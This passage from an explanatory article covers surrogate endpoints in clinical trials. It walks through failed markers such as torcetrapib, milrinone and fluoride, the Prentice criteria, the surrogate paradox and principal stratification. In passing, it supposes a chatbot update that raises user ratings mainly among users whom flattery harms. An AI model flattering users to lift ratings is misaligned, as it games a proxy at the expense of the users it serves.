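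The benefit is well established, but the mechanism isn't. Fleming speculated that the cells might have killed more bacteria by an amount too small for the test to detect, or that the drug might have helped the body take up antibiotics. Under the first explanation, bacterial killing is still the right thing to measure with a more sensitive test, but under the second, even a better test would not have shown the benefit.

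A surrogate can also mislead when it is measured too early. In the diabetes trial that found a benefit for eyesight, the early trends in microaneurysms (small bulges in the blood vessels of the retina) were in the wrong direction. Anyone who had stopped the trial then and used microaneurysms as a surrogate would have concluded that tight control was bad for the eyes.

Checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs, may prolong life through effects that appear long after the first scans. DeMets and colleagues report that across trials the drugs' effects on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died had a correlation of only 0.42 with their effects on survival (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.81). To capture more of the benefit, they suggest measuring how long each patient's tumour stays smaller, counting patients whose tumours don't shrink as zero. If a drug doubles both the share of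 patients who respond and the length of their responses, the average across all patients quadruples.

They add that such a measure would still be fairly insensitive to a drug's unintended effects. Improving a marker in this way makes researchers less likely to discard a good drug but gives little protection against a harmful one.

Nobody knows how often a drug that failed to improve a marker would have helped patients. A drug that improves the marker reaches patients, and a later trial may expose its harm. Developers usually abandon a drug that doesn't improve the marker, so nobody runs the trial that could show its benefit.

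### The drug has effects unrelated to the disease

Fleming and DeMets thought that unintended effects of the drug were usually the most plausible reason for a failed surrogate. These effects may have nothing to do with the disease, so studying it more closely may not help researchers anticipate them.

Early treatments to lower cholesterol improved the marker without reducing total deaths. Fleming and DeMets describe a pooled analysis of 50 randomised trials of diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. On average, the treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. For those figures to balance, coronary disease must have accounted for roughly 70% of the deaths. The fall in cholesterol accurately predicted the fall in coronary deaths, but not the rise in deaths from other causes. Statins,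 which were stronger and came later, did reduce total deaths.

#### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib was the first CETP blocker to reach a large trial, and it had a much bigger effect on cholesterol than dalcetrapib did. The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 patients with cardiovascular disease or diabetes. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. *Unravelling HDL* reports that torcetrapib raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by nearly 25%. If both markers had been good surrogates for this drug, it should have saved many lives.

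Instead, cardiovascular events rose by 25% and deaths by 58%, according to *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025). The trial ended early, in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports that the death rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 250 patients.

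Smaller trials that looked at patients' arteries also found no benefit. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* describes one with 900 patients who had inherited high cholesterol. Torcetrapib raised their HDL by 52% but didn't slow the thickening of their neck arteries. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* describes another, with 910 patients. The drug had no benefit overall, but fatty deposits shrank more in the quarter of patients whose HDL rose most. Such a result can mislead, as it did in CAST, where the patients who responded well made the drugs look effective.

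As a side effect, torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) by 5.4 points in ILLUMINATE. *High-Density Lipoprotein* notes that the drug also raised blood pressure in rats, which don't make CETP, so blocking CETP can't have been the cause. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* links the rise to the drug stimulating the hormone system that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium.

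Whether this side effect caused the deaths is much less certain. *Beyond Body Weight*, a recent review, treats it as settled that the deaths came from the drug's effects on blood pressure, hormones and salts. The trial's investigators were more cautious and did not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than the others. Deaths also rose from causes other than heart disease, which blood pressure doesn't easily explain. However, the investigators did find more deaths among patients whose potassium fell by more than the median.

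Neither of those comparisons is strong evidence, because the trial randomized who got torcetrapib, not whose blood pressure rose or whose potassium fell. Patients whose blood pressure rose a lot may have had healthier hearts to begin with, and those who lost a lot of potassium may have been sicker.

*High-Density Lipoprotein* rejects the side-effect explanation as highly unlikely. By its calculation, if the theory behind the drug were correct, the fall in LDL should have cut deaths by 25% and the rise in HDL should have cut them by 75%. A side effect would have had to cancel both reductions and then raise deaths further.

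The argument is good against HDL as a surrogate, but weak against side effects as the cause of the extra deaths. Multiplying the expected benefits gives a relative risk of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. To turn this into the observed 1.58, side effects would have had to multiply the death rate by more than eight, which is hard to believe. But if raising HDL does nothing, as the dalcetrapib trial suggests, side effects only had to double the death rate, and encainide and flecainide did more than that. If 550 days was too short for lower LDL to save many lives, an even smaller increase would have been enough. Most likely, HDL was a poor surrogate and the drug was also toxic.

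Brody and colleagues searched blood samples from ILLUMINATE for the source of the toxicity. After three months on torcetrapib, the levels of 200 proteins had changed. The researchers used Mendelian randomisation, which compares people who have inherited different levels of a protein to estimate what the protein does to their health. They found four proteins whose changes on torcetrapib would be expected to raise blood pressure, which the drug did.

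The evidence on one of the four proteins, PDE5A, is mixed. Torcetrapib lowered its level, and the genetic analysis links lower levels to higher blood pressure and more heart disease. But sildenafil, which blocks PDE5A, lowers blood pressure. Brody and colleagues say that the direction of the link depends on the tissue. The listed proteins are only possible causes of the harm, and the blood samples could not have revealed harm confined to other tissues. Still, the method needs only a few hundred patients, so researchers might one day use it to detect possible harm before thousands take a drug.

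#### Milrinone and other heart drugs

In heart failure the heart pumps too little blood, and patients become breathless and easily exhausted. Milrinone makes the heart contract more forcefully. Early studies found that it increased how much blood the heart pumped and let patients exercise longer. But the FDA was concerned because other drugs that stimulate the heart had proved harmful over the long term, and researchers ran a trial to count deaths.

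The trial, PROMISE, enrolled 1,088 patients with severe heart failure. All of them received the standard drugs and were randomly assigned to take either milrinone or a placebo as well. DeMets writes that the trial was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in deaths. Instead, 29% of the patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% on placebo (p = 0.04).

A p-value of 0.04 alone is fairly thin evidence of harm, but several other heart drugs had similar results. The vesnarinone figures are from DeMets, and those for the other drugs are from Fleming and DeMets.

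| Drug | Effect on the marker | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Milrinone | More blood pumped, longer exercise | 29%, against 23% on placebo |
| Flosequinan | Longer exercise | Relative risk 1.43 |
| Vesnarinone (120 mg) | Longer exercise, fewer symptoms | 16 deaths, against 6 |
| Quinidine | 50% kept a normal rhythm for a year, against 25% | 2.9%, against 0.8% |
| Lidocaine | A third fewer episodes of rapid ventricular beats | About a third more deaths |

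Milrinone probably harmed patients because driving a failing heart harder wears it out or disturbs its rhythm. Flosequinan, however, works mainly by widening blood vessels, which reduces the heart's workload, so overstimulation probably can't explain every failure in the table. Pumping capacity may also be mostly a sign of how damaged the heart is, in which case the drugs improved the sign without changing the damage.

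Exercise tolerance matters to patients in itself, much as satisfaction matters to chatbot users. A very ill patient might reasonably accept a higher risk of death to be able to climb the stairs. Fleming and DeMets agree that better exercise tolerance is a real benefit, but argue that patients and doctors can hardly make this choice without knowing the drug's effect on deaths.

#### Fluoride

Many women lose bone after menopause, and those with osteoporosis break bones easily. Sodium fluoride stimulates the body to make bone, and it became widely used for osteoporosis without FDA approval. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial in which Riggs and colleagues randomly assigned 202 women who had already had spinal fractures to fluoride or placebo and followed them for four years. DeMets adds that all the women took calcium.

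In the women on fluoride, bone density rose by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. But they had 72 new fractures outside the spine, against 24 in the women on placebo (p = 0.01). They also had more spinal fractures, 163 against 136, though this difference is much smaller. Some women broke several bones, so the counts overstate the amount of independent evidence.

The trial by Riggs and colleagues established that fluoride produced more bone and more fractures outside the spine. They concluded that fluoride made the bone brittle, an interpretation that is plausible because a bone's strength depends on its structure as well as its density. Unlike torcetrapib, fluoride did its harm in the tissue that the marker was measuring, but a density scan still couldn't detect it.

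### Why the predictions didn't carry over

In nearly all these cases, the marker predicted well how patients would do without the drug. People with high HDL had less heart disease, people with low CD4 counts were closer to AIDS, and heart failure patients lived longer if they could exercise longer. In a trial of epoetin, which Fleming also described in his talk, such a prediction failed within a single group of patients.

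Epoetin makes the body produce more red blood cells, and a standard dose partly corrects the shortage in patients with kidney failure. A trial tested whether a higher dose, enough to bring the haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) back to normal, would prevent deaths and heart attacks. In both groups, patients whose haematocrit was 10 points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so it should have cut deaths by at least 25%. Instead, deaths were 30% higher on the high dose than on the standard dose.

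Fleming attributes the extra deaths to effects outside the intended mechanism, probably blood clots. If a higher haematocrit doesn't in itself help patients, these effects raised deaths by 30%. If it helps as much as the comparison between patients suggested, they must have raised deaths by about 70%, since 1.3 divided by 0.75 is about 1.7. The trial can't show which is true because it measured only the combined effect.

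Patients with a naturally high haematocrit may have less kidney damage and less inflammation, and they may eat better. A drug that raises haematocrit directly doesn't give patients those advantages, and it has other effects that we can't detect by comparing patients with naturally high and low haematocrit.

A marker that has worked for one drug can also mislead about another. By the time torcetrapib reached its large trial, lower LDL had been a reliable sign that statins were saving lives, but it didn't show torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure. Bone density can mislead in the same way. According to the Institute for Progress, the FDA formally accepted it as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials in December 2025, after an effort that began in 2013 and drew on decades of trials. Fluoride also raised bone density, but patients taking it broke more bones.

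Researchers may never find out which diagram applies to a given failure. Buyse and colleagues point out that the data from such trials usually can't prove a biological explanation, even when it is true. They also argue that a marker can mislead without any special biology. This can happen because the treatment has direct effects, because patients differ, or because doctors see the marker change and alter the rest of the patient's care.

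## Testing a surrogate within a single trial

When a trial measures both the surrogate and the true outcome, researchers don't need to know how the drug works to check whether the surrogate captured its effect. Prentice set out the standard version of this check in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, published in April 1989, the month the CAST investigators stopped encainide and flecainide. His definition of a surrogate was much stricter than the one in companion papers, which described a surrogate as something well correlated with the true outcome, ideally with a biological reason for the link.

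### Prentice's definition and criteria

A trial usually tests the null hypothesis that the treatment makes no difference. Prentice defined a surrogate as a measurement for which testing whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. A surrogate can meet this definition without showing how large the effect on the true outcome is.

To make the definition something researchers can check, write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the true outcome. Statisticians usually list four conditions, known as the Prentice criteria:

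1. T affects S.
2. T affects Y.
3. S predicts Y.
4. Among patients with the same S, knowing T doesn't improve the prediction of Y, or P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

P(Y | S) means the probability of the outcome among patients with a given value of the surrogate. Prentice's own operational criteria were the two about predicting Y. The other two ensure that the trial has a treatment effect for the surrogate to explain.

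The last criterion matters most, because it means a treatment can't change the risk of the outcome without changing the surrogate. A group's risk is the average of the risks at each level of the surrogate, weighted by the number of patients at each level. Suppose that 10% of people with high blood pressure have a stroke, against 4% of everyone else, and that these two figures are the same with or without a certain drug. If the drug cuts the share of people with high blood pressure from 50% to 20%, the stroke rate falls from 7% to 5.2%. If the drug doesn't change that share, the stroke rate stays at 7%.

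Conversely, an effect on the surrogate implies an effect on the outcome only if S predicts Y and the changes in S don't cancel out. A drug might move some patients from medium to low risk and others from medium to high, leaving the average risk unchanged. Prentice excluded such cases by assumption and thought this would usually do no harm. Cancelling can't happen when the surrogate has only two values, and Molenberghs et al. (2002) point out that the criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary.

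Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the last criterion is to satisfy. His colleagues wanted to judge screening programmes by how many women developed "advanced" cancer, which would be quicker than counting deaths. The criterion requires that women without an advanced diagnosis have the same risk of dying from breast cancer whether or not they were screened, so the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough to include almost every dangerous tumour. Women with an advanced diagnosis must also have the same risk whether or not they were screened. This requires a narrow definition, because a broad one would include tumours that screening had caught at a more treatable stage. It's not obvious that any definition meets both requirements.

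### Why a trial can't prove the last criterion

One way to test the last criterion is to adjust for the surrogate and check whether the treatment still has a statistically significant effect. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) applies this test to a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The trial followed 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years and counted heart attacks and deaths from coronary heart disease. The table shows how many men had one of these events, grouped by their cholesterol after one year.

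| Cholesterol at one year (mg/dl) | Placebo | Cholestyramine |
|---|---|---|
| Under 180 | 0 of 7 | 9 of 106 (8.5%) |
| 180–230 | 8 of 91 (8.8%) | 34 of 675 (5.0%) |
| 230–280 | 78 of 1,069 (7.3%) | 54 of 742 (7.3%) |
| 280–330 | 64 of 636 (10.1%) | 23 of 304 (7.6%) |
| Over 330 | 18 of 115 (15.7%) | 10 of 61 (16.4%) |
| All | 168 of 1,918 (8.8%) | 130 of 1,888 (6.9%) |

If cholesterol met the last criterion, the two percentages in each row would differ only by chance. That holds in the 230–280 row. The rows with the largest differences have few events in at least one group, so those differences could easily be due to chance.

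Freedman and colleagues first checked whether the gap between drug and placebo varied from row to row by more than chance would explain. It didn't, so they estimated a single gap across all the rows, measured as a difference in the log odds of an event, where zero means no effect. The drug's effect was −0.261 before adjusting for cholesterol (p = 0.03) and −0.131 afterwards (p = 0.3). The remaining effect was not significant, so cholesterol passed the test.

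As Freedman and colleagues say, passing in this way is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the leftover effect runs from about −0.39 to 0.13, so apart from its effect on measured cholesterol, the drug might have cut the odds of a coronary event by a third or raised them by 14%. A leftover effect of zero fits the data, but so does one of −0.261, which would mean that cholesterol explained none of the benefit. A separate test of the change from −0.261 to −0.131 gave p = 0.024, which is reasonable evidence that cholesterol explained some of it.

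A surrogate is also more likely to pass this test in an imprecise trial, because the leftover effect is less likely to reach significance. Requiring a significant treatment effect on Y first rules out the smallest trials, but it doesn't help much when that effect is barely significant, because adjusting for almost anything related to the treatment can then make it nonsignificant.

A good surrogate can also fail the test. Freedman and colleagues thought cholesterol might have explained only half of the benefit because total cholesterol stands in for something more specific, such as LDL, or because one reading can't represent seven years. A person's cholesterol also varies a lot. Adjusting for a noisy measurement removes only part of the effect that runs through the thing it measures, so some of the treatment effect remains even if the last criterion is true.

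### The proportion of the effect explained

Because passing the test says so little, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect adjusted for S ÷ unadjusted effect)

Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients. If it prevents 4 per 100 when we compare patients with the same surrogate value, the proportion explained is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. If adjusting for the surrogate leaves no effect, the proportion is 100%, as the last Prentice criterion requires.

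Despite its name, this "proportion" can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 patients overall, but patients on it have 5 more deaths per 100 than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is then 1 − (5 ÷ −10), or 150%. A simple reading is that the drug prevents 15 deaths through the surrogate and causes 5 as a side effect. If the drug instead prevents 12 deaths per 100 after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion is 1 − (−12 ÷ −10), or −20%. On the same reading, the drug makes the surrogate slightly worse but helps patients by another route.

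Taylor, Wang and Thiébaut (2005), in *Counterfactual Links to the Proportion of Treatment Effect Explained*, call this proportion a useful concept. But it is very hard to estimate. For cholestyramine, the estimate was 50%, with a confidence interval from 7% to 591%. The formula divides one uncertain number by another, so the ratio can take almost any value when the unadjusted effect could be close to zero.

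Estimating precisely how much of a treatment's effect a surrogate explains requires a large effect. Freedman and colleagues calculated the chance that a trial would show a surrogate explaining at least half of the effect if it in fact explained all of it. That chance depends on the size of the effect relative to its standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance. When the effect is twice its standard error, roughly the threshold for statistical significance, the chance is 39% in the most favourable case they considered. At four times the standard error, it is 92%. Showing that the surrogate explains at least three-quarters of the effect is harder, with a chance of 25% at four times the standard error and 73% at eight.

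In the cholestyramine trial, the effect was 2.1 times its standard error. For the effect to reach four times its standard error, the trial would have needed about 3.5 times as many men, or some 13,000, followed for just as long.

The share of the effect that a surrogate explains also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which an exposure multiplies the odds of disease by 7.4, or by 2.7 after adjusting for the surrogate. The surrogate explains 50% of the effect if it is measured by the logarithm of the odds ratio, but 73% if it is measured by the odds ratio minus one (6.4 before adjustment and 1.7 after). There is often too little data to tell which scale is right.

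Statisticians are now fairly dismissive of the measure. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, call it highly unstable and say it depends on strict assumptions that don't always hold. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026), which deals with surrogates measured repeatedly, treats values outside 0–100% as a warning. Such values can arise when the part of the treatment's effect that doesn't pass through the surrogate is negative, which is also one way the surrogate paradox can occur.

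### A surrogate paradox worked through

The paradox can happen even when the treatment has no side effects. Suppose there are 100 people, and S = 1 is normally the good value of the surrogate. The treatment moves S from 0 to 1 in 40 of them, but S = 1 is bad for these people, perhaps because the abnormal reading was their body's way of compensating for some other fault. Their outcome is Y = 1 − S. The treatment doesn't change S in the other 60, whose outcome is Y = S. Half of them have S = 0 and half have S = 1.

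| People | S untreated | S treated | Outcome untreated | Outcome treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 | Good | Bad |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | Bad | Bad |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | Good | Good |

The treatment raises the share of people with S = 1 from 30% to 70% and cuts the share with good outcomes from 70% to 30%.

The surrogate passes nearly every check that researchers might run. People with S = 1 do better than people with S = 0, among both the treated and the untreated. If doctors could set S directly, setting it to 1 for everyone would give 60 good outcomes and setting it to 0 would give 40, so raising S helps on average. The treatment can affect the outcome only through S, because each person's outcome depends only on their own S.

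The last Prentice criterion fails, however. To see this, sort a large trial's patients by S and count the good outcomes per 100 people in each group:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| S = 0 | 40 of 70 (57%) | 0 of 30 (0%) |

The criterion requires the two percentages in each row to match, but treated people do 57 percentage points worse than untreated people with the same S.

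We can see the failure only because somebody measured Y in treated people. Suppose a company measured only S in its trial and took the link between S and Y from records of untreated patients. In those records, 100% of people with S = 1 and 57% of people with S = 0 had good outcomes. Since the treatment raises the share with S = 1 to 70%, the company would predict good outcomes in 87% of treated people, but only 30% would have them.

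The proportion explained also fails in this example. The unadjusted effect is −40 points and the adjusted effect is −57, so the proportion is 1 − 57/40, or −43%, even though the treatment's entire effect passes through S. Adjusting for S misleads here because it compares different kinds of people. Every untreated person with S = 1 belongs to the group that benefits from it, while 40 of the 70 treated people with S = 1 belong to the group it harms.

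*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* distinguishes comparing patients who happen to have the same S from running an experiment that holds S fixed. It adds that the opposite error is also possible, where a surrogate satisfies the last criterion even though the treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't cause the treatment's effect on the outcome.

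### Where the paradox comes from

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, traced the paradox to three sources, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. Could the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Could confounding, where something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome, explain the link between them? Could the treatment change the surrogate in people other than those who would benefit from that change?

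A treatment can improve the surrogate and still cause harm by another route, as torcetrapib did through its side effects. May and Gillen illustrate this with an invented trial of 100 patients per group, where lower surrogate readings are better. The treatment raises the number of patients with low readings from 10 to 30 and cuts the number with high readings from 60 to 30. In both groups, patients with lower readings die less often. But at every level of the surrogate, the death rate is 20 points higher on the treatment, and overall 60% of treated patients die, against 45% of controls. Without the extra 20 points, the better readings would have lowered the death rate to 40%. The proportion explained is 1 − 20/15, or −33%.

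Because of confounding, a surrogate can correlate almost perfectly with an outcome even when the treatment moves the two in opposite directions. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a trait such as good general health raises both. The treatment raises everyone's surrogate by one point and lowers everyone's outcome by one point. If the trait adds ten points to each, the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is 0.94. Increasing the trait's effect brings the correlation as close to 1 as you like, but the treatment still harms every patient.

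May and Gillen's real example is CARET, a trial of beta-carotene supplements to prevent cancer in smokers. Within each group, people who got more beta-carotene from their diet survived better, but the group that took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. Smokers who eat a lot of vegetables probably differ from other smokers in many ways, which would explain why beta-carotene looked protective. Those differences don't explain why the supplements did harm, so they probably had a harmful side effect as well.

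The 40 people in the worked example illustrate VanderWeele's remaining source, which he calls a lack of transitivity. A treatment can raise S on average, and S can raise Y on average, without the treatment raising Y, because the two effects can occur in different people. In the example, the treatment raised S only in people for whom a higher S was harmful, while the average benefit of S came entirely from people the treatment didn't affect. A chatbot update could do the same thing if it raised ratings mainly among users whom flattery harms.

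*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) attributes the paradox to an unmeasured factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome, and to researchers not having observed the outcome. In the worked example, the unmeasured factor is which kind of person someone is. If doctors could recognise the 40 people, they wouldn't treat them. The paper also counts it as a paradox when the surrogate points to harm but the treatment helps.

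If the answer to all three of VanderWeele's questions is "probably not", researchers can have more confidence in the surrogate. But those answers are judgements, limited by what the researchers know about the drug.

#### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Statisticians have also looked for conditions that guarantee the paradox won't happen. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set that works for any kind of measurement:

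- In each group, patients with better values of S tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment shifts S upwards, or at least not downwards, at every point in its range.
- At any given value of S, treated patients do no worse than untreated ones.

If all of these hold, a benefit on the surrogate implies a benefit on the outcome. The condition about treated patients with the same S is weaker than the last Prentice criterion, because it rules out extra harm by another route but allows extra benefit. The worked example and May and Gillen's invented trial both satisfy the other two conditions but fail this one.

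These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A drug that does a lot of good through the surrogate and a little harm through a side effect breaks the condition about patients with the same S, but it still helps patients overall. Hsiao and Parast (2026) complain in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* that this leaves researchers with little guidance on whether a surrogate that fails one of the conditions is invalid or just imperfect.

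A guarantee about the average also leaves room for harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines the paradox as a treatment harming more people than can be explained by harm at the two steps, from treatment to surrogate and from surrogate to outcome. The worked example has no such paradox, because the treatment harms 40 people and S = 1 harms the same 40. In the extreme case of the paradox, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome, but the treatment still harms some people. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), researchers have since worked out limits on how many people a treatment could harm despite favourable surrogate results.

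A surrogate can lead to bad decisions even if it moves in the same direction as the outcome in every patient. Xu and colleagues consider a treatment that improves both the outcome and the surrogate in every patient, but helps most where the surrogate improves least. For example, the treatment might improve the outcome by 3 points and the surrogate by 3 points in half of the patients, and the outcome by 1 point and the surrogate by 5 points in the other half. If there is only enough of the treatment for half of the patients, a doctor who goes by the surrogate will give it to those who gain 1 point. Choosing patients at random would give an average gain of 2 points per treated patient.

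### Principal stratification

The last Prentice criterion compares treated and untreated patients who ended up with the same S. But the treatment affects S, so even in a randomised trial, the treated and untreated patients with a given S may be quite different. Frangakis and Rubin (2002) point out in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* that the standard methods of adjusting for a variable measured after treatment therefore don't estimate causal effects.

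Their alternative is to classify each patient by two values, the S they would have without the treatment and the S they would have with it. Like age or sex, this pair is a characteristic of the patient that the treatment can't change. Within each class, known as a principal stratum, the comparison between treated and untreated patients is still randomised.

*Hard, harder, hardest* describes what we would hope to see with a good surrogate. The treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome in patients whose surrogate value it wouldn't change, and some effect in patients whose surrogate value it would change. *Informed decision‐making* uses the term "causal necessity" for the requirement that the treatment can affect the outcome only if it affects the surrogate.

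This solves the problem of comparing different kinds of people, but it doesn't prevent the paradox. In the worked example, the surrogate is perfect by this standard, because the treatment affects the outcomes of all 40 people whose S it changes and of nobody else. But it makes those outcomes worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points*, the paper that defined the surrogate paradox, shows that a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's last criterion, Frangakis and Rubin's, or one based on causal diagrams, and still produce the paradox. To exclude it, researchers have to check whether the treatment affects the outcome in each stratum, and in which direction.

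#### Assumptions nobody can test

Each patient either takes the treatment or doesn't, so researchers see only one value of each pair. If an untreated patient has S = 0, researchers can't tell from the trial whether the treatment would have raised S.

Researchers usually begin by assuming that the treatment never lowers anyone's S. With that assumption, the trial in the worked example does reveal the size of each stratum. The 30% of untreated people with S = 1 must have S = 1 either way, the 30% of treated people with S = 0 must have S = 0 either way, and the remaining 40% are the people whose S the treatment raises. But the trial doesn't show how each stratum fared. Here are two versions of events, with the number of good outcomes in each stratum:

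| Stratum | People | Version A: untreated, then treated | Version B: untreated, then treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment raises S | 40 | 40, then 0 | 10, then 30 |
| S = 0 either way | 30 | 0, then 0 | 30, then 0 |
| S = 1 either way | 30 | 30, then 30 | 30, then 0 |

Version A is the original example, in which the treatment harms exactly the people whose surrogate improves. In version B, it greatly helps those people and harms everyone else through some other mechanism. The two versions call for opposite policies, since under B doctors should identify the people whose surrogate responds and treat only them. But a trial would produce identical results under both, so recruiting more patients wouldn't help tell them apart. Among untreated people, 100% of those with S = 1 and 57% of those with S = 0 would have good outcomes. Among treated people, the figures would be 43% and 0%.

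Researchers can choose between the versions by assuming that the treatment has no effect on people whose S it doesn't change. That assumption rules out version B and determines every number in version A. But this assumption is causal necessity itself, one of the properties we wanted to test. Other assumptions, some of them more plausible, could narrow the possibilities, but they too would have to come from outside the trial's data.

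Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, asked the framework's supporters to explain how useful it is for estimating the causal effects that people care about. The question is reasonable, because a doctor who can't tell which stratum a patient belongs to can't act on the effect in that stratum. Principal stratification is still a good way to define precisely what a surrogate should do, even when nobody can check whether it does.

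### Applying the result to the next drug

Even a proof of the last Prentice criterion would cover only the trial's treatment and control groups. The trial provides no data on how S relates to Y in patients taking the next drug.

Prentice's definition makes a surrogate valid only for the treatments under comparison. He wrote that blood pressure might be a surrogate for coronary heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to work in a comparison of cholesterol drugs. Smoking records might be a surrogate for lung cancer in a comparison of education programmes that aim to prevent it, but they would be useless for comparing preventive drugs. He did think that good evidence for one treatment could support using the surrogate for closely related ones, such as different schedules of mammograms.

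Even so, Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that met his standard. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the treated group improved more than the controls on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease did not appear. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take many years to have its full benefit, and may never completely undo the damage from earlier exposure. Then two people with the same blood pressure today could have different risks if one had higher blood pressure in the past.

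May and Gillen conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate for every combination of treatment and disease without running trials that measure the true outcome. But a trial that measures the true outcome already answers the question the surrogate was supposed to answer. Hsiao and Parast call it "arguably, irrelevant" whether the conditions that exclude the paradox hold in a completed trial. We have both results from that trial, so we already know whether the paradox occurred. We need to know the chance of a paradox in a new trial that measures only the surrogate.

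*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) tries to estimate that chance using one completed trial that measured both S and Y and a new trial that measured only S. The method lets the relationship between S and Y in the new trial differ from the old one by a controlled amount and calculates how often the new treatment turns out to be harmful. The paper calls the result a resilience probability, a confusing name because a low value is good, and applies the method to two HIV trials.

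With a single completed trial, the researchers have to choose how much the relationship between S and Y can change, and the result depends on that choice. Hsiao and Parast's 2026 version estimates this from several completed trials. They fit a curve linking S to Y separately for the treated and control groups, and measure how much each curve varies from trial to trial. They then draw a plausible curve for each group in the new trial, use it with the new trial's surrogate measurements to simulate outcomes, and calculate the treatment effect. If they repeat this 500 times and the treatment does harm in 40 of the simulations, the resilience probability is 8%.

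This is more useful than a pass or fail because a developer can weigh an 8% chance of harm against the cost of a longer trial. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* estimates the same kind of risk while allowing for patients' characteristics. It says that neither of the main approaches to validating surrogates fully rules out the paradox, so it makes sense to estimate the remaining risk.

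The resilience probability is reliable only if the new trial resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other. The 2026 robust framework for surrogate markers is more cautious. It tests whether a surrogate still gives the correct direction of the treatment effect across a range of possible populations, but researchers have to specify the range. A drug with a new kind of side effect could fall outside any range they would think to specify. If researchers had estimated a resilience probability for torcetrapib from the statin trials, using LDL as the surrogate, it would probably have been reassuringly low.

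## Testing a surrogate across many trials

A single trial gives only one pair of treatment effects, so researchers assess trial-level validity by pooling many trials in a meta-analysis. They plot each trial as a point, with its effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the true outcome on the other, and check how closely the points follow a line. (For a chatbot, each A/B test would supply a point.)

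### One point per comparison

*Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers* (Daniels and Hughes, 1997) applied this approach to CD4 counts, using 15 trials of HIV drugs from an NIH-funded network. Some trials had three or four groups, so there were 24 comparisons between a new treatment and a standard one or a placebo. For each comparison, Daniels and Hughes calculated the effect on CD4 counts after six months and the hazard ratio for AIDS or death over two years. A hazard ratio is similar to a relative risk, but it compares how fast events happen in the two groups.

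They then fitted a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on CD4 count + scatter

If the slope b is zero, a treatment's effect on the CD4 count does not help predict its effect on the outcome. If the intercept a is not zero, drugs that leave the CD4 count unchanged still help or harm patients on average, so they must act by some other route. The scatter is how far each treatment's real effect on the outcome lies from the line. With no scatter, the effect on the CD4 count would predict the effect on the outcome exactly.

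Chance also affects where each point falls. If the treated group happens to include sicker patients, its CD4 counts and death rate will both tend to be worse, so the points can fall along a line even when the drugs do nothing. Daniels and Hughes estimated this effect within each trial and adjusted for it.

The trials gave decisive evidence of a link between CD4 count and the rate of AIDS or death. Each extra 10 CD4 cells was associated with a rate about 9% lower. The data fitted a line with an intercept of zero, with little scatter.

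CD4 counts look like a much better surrogate here than in Fleming and DeMets' review of 16 AIDS trials, where they were almost useless for judging treatments. That review recorded only whether each effect was statistically significant, so a gain of 15 cells could count the same as a gain of 70. The size of the gain probably carries much of the useful information.

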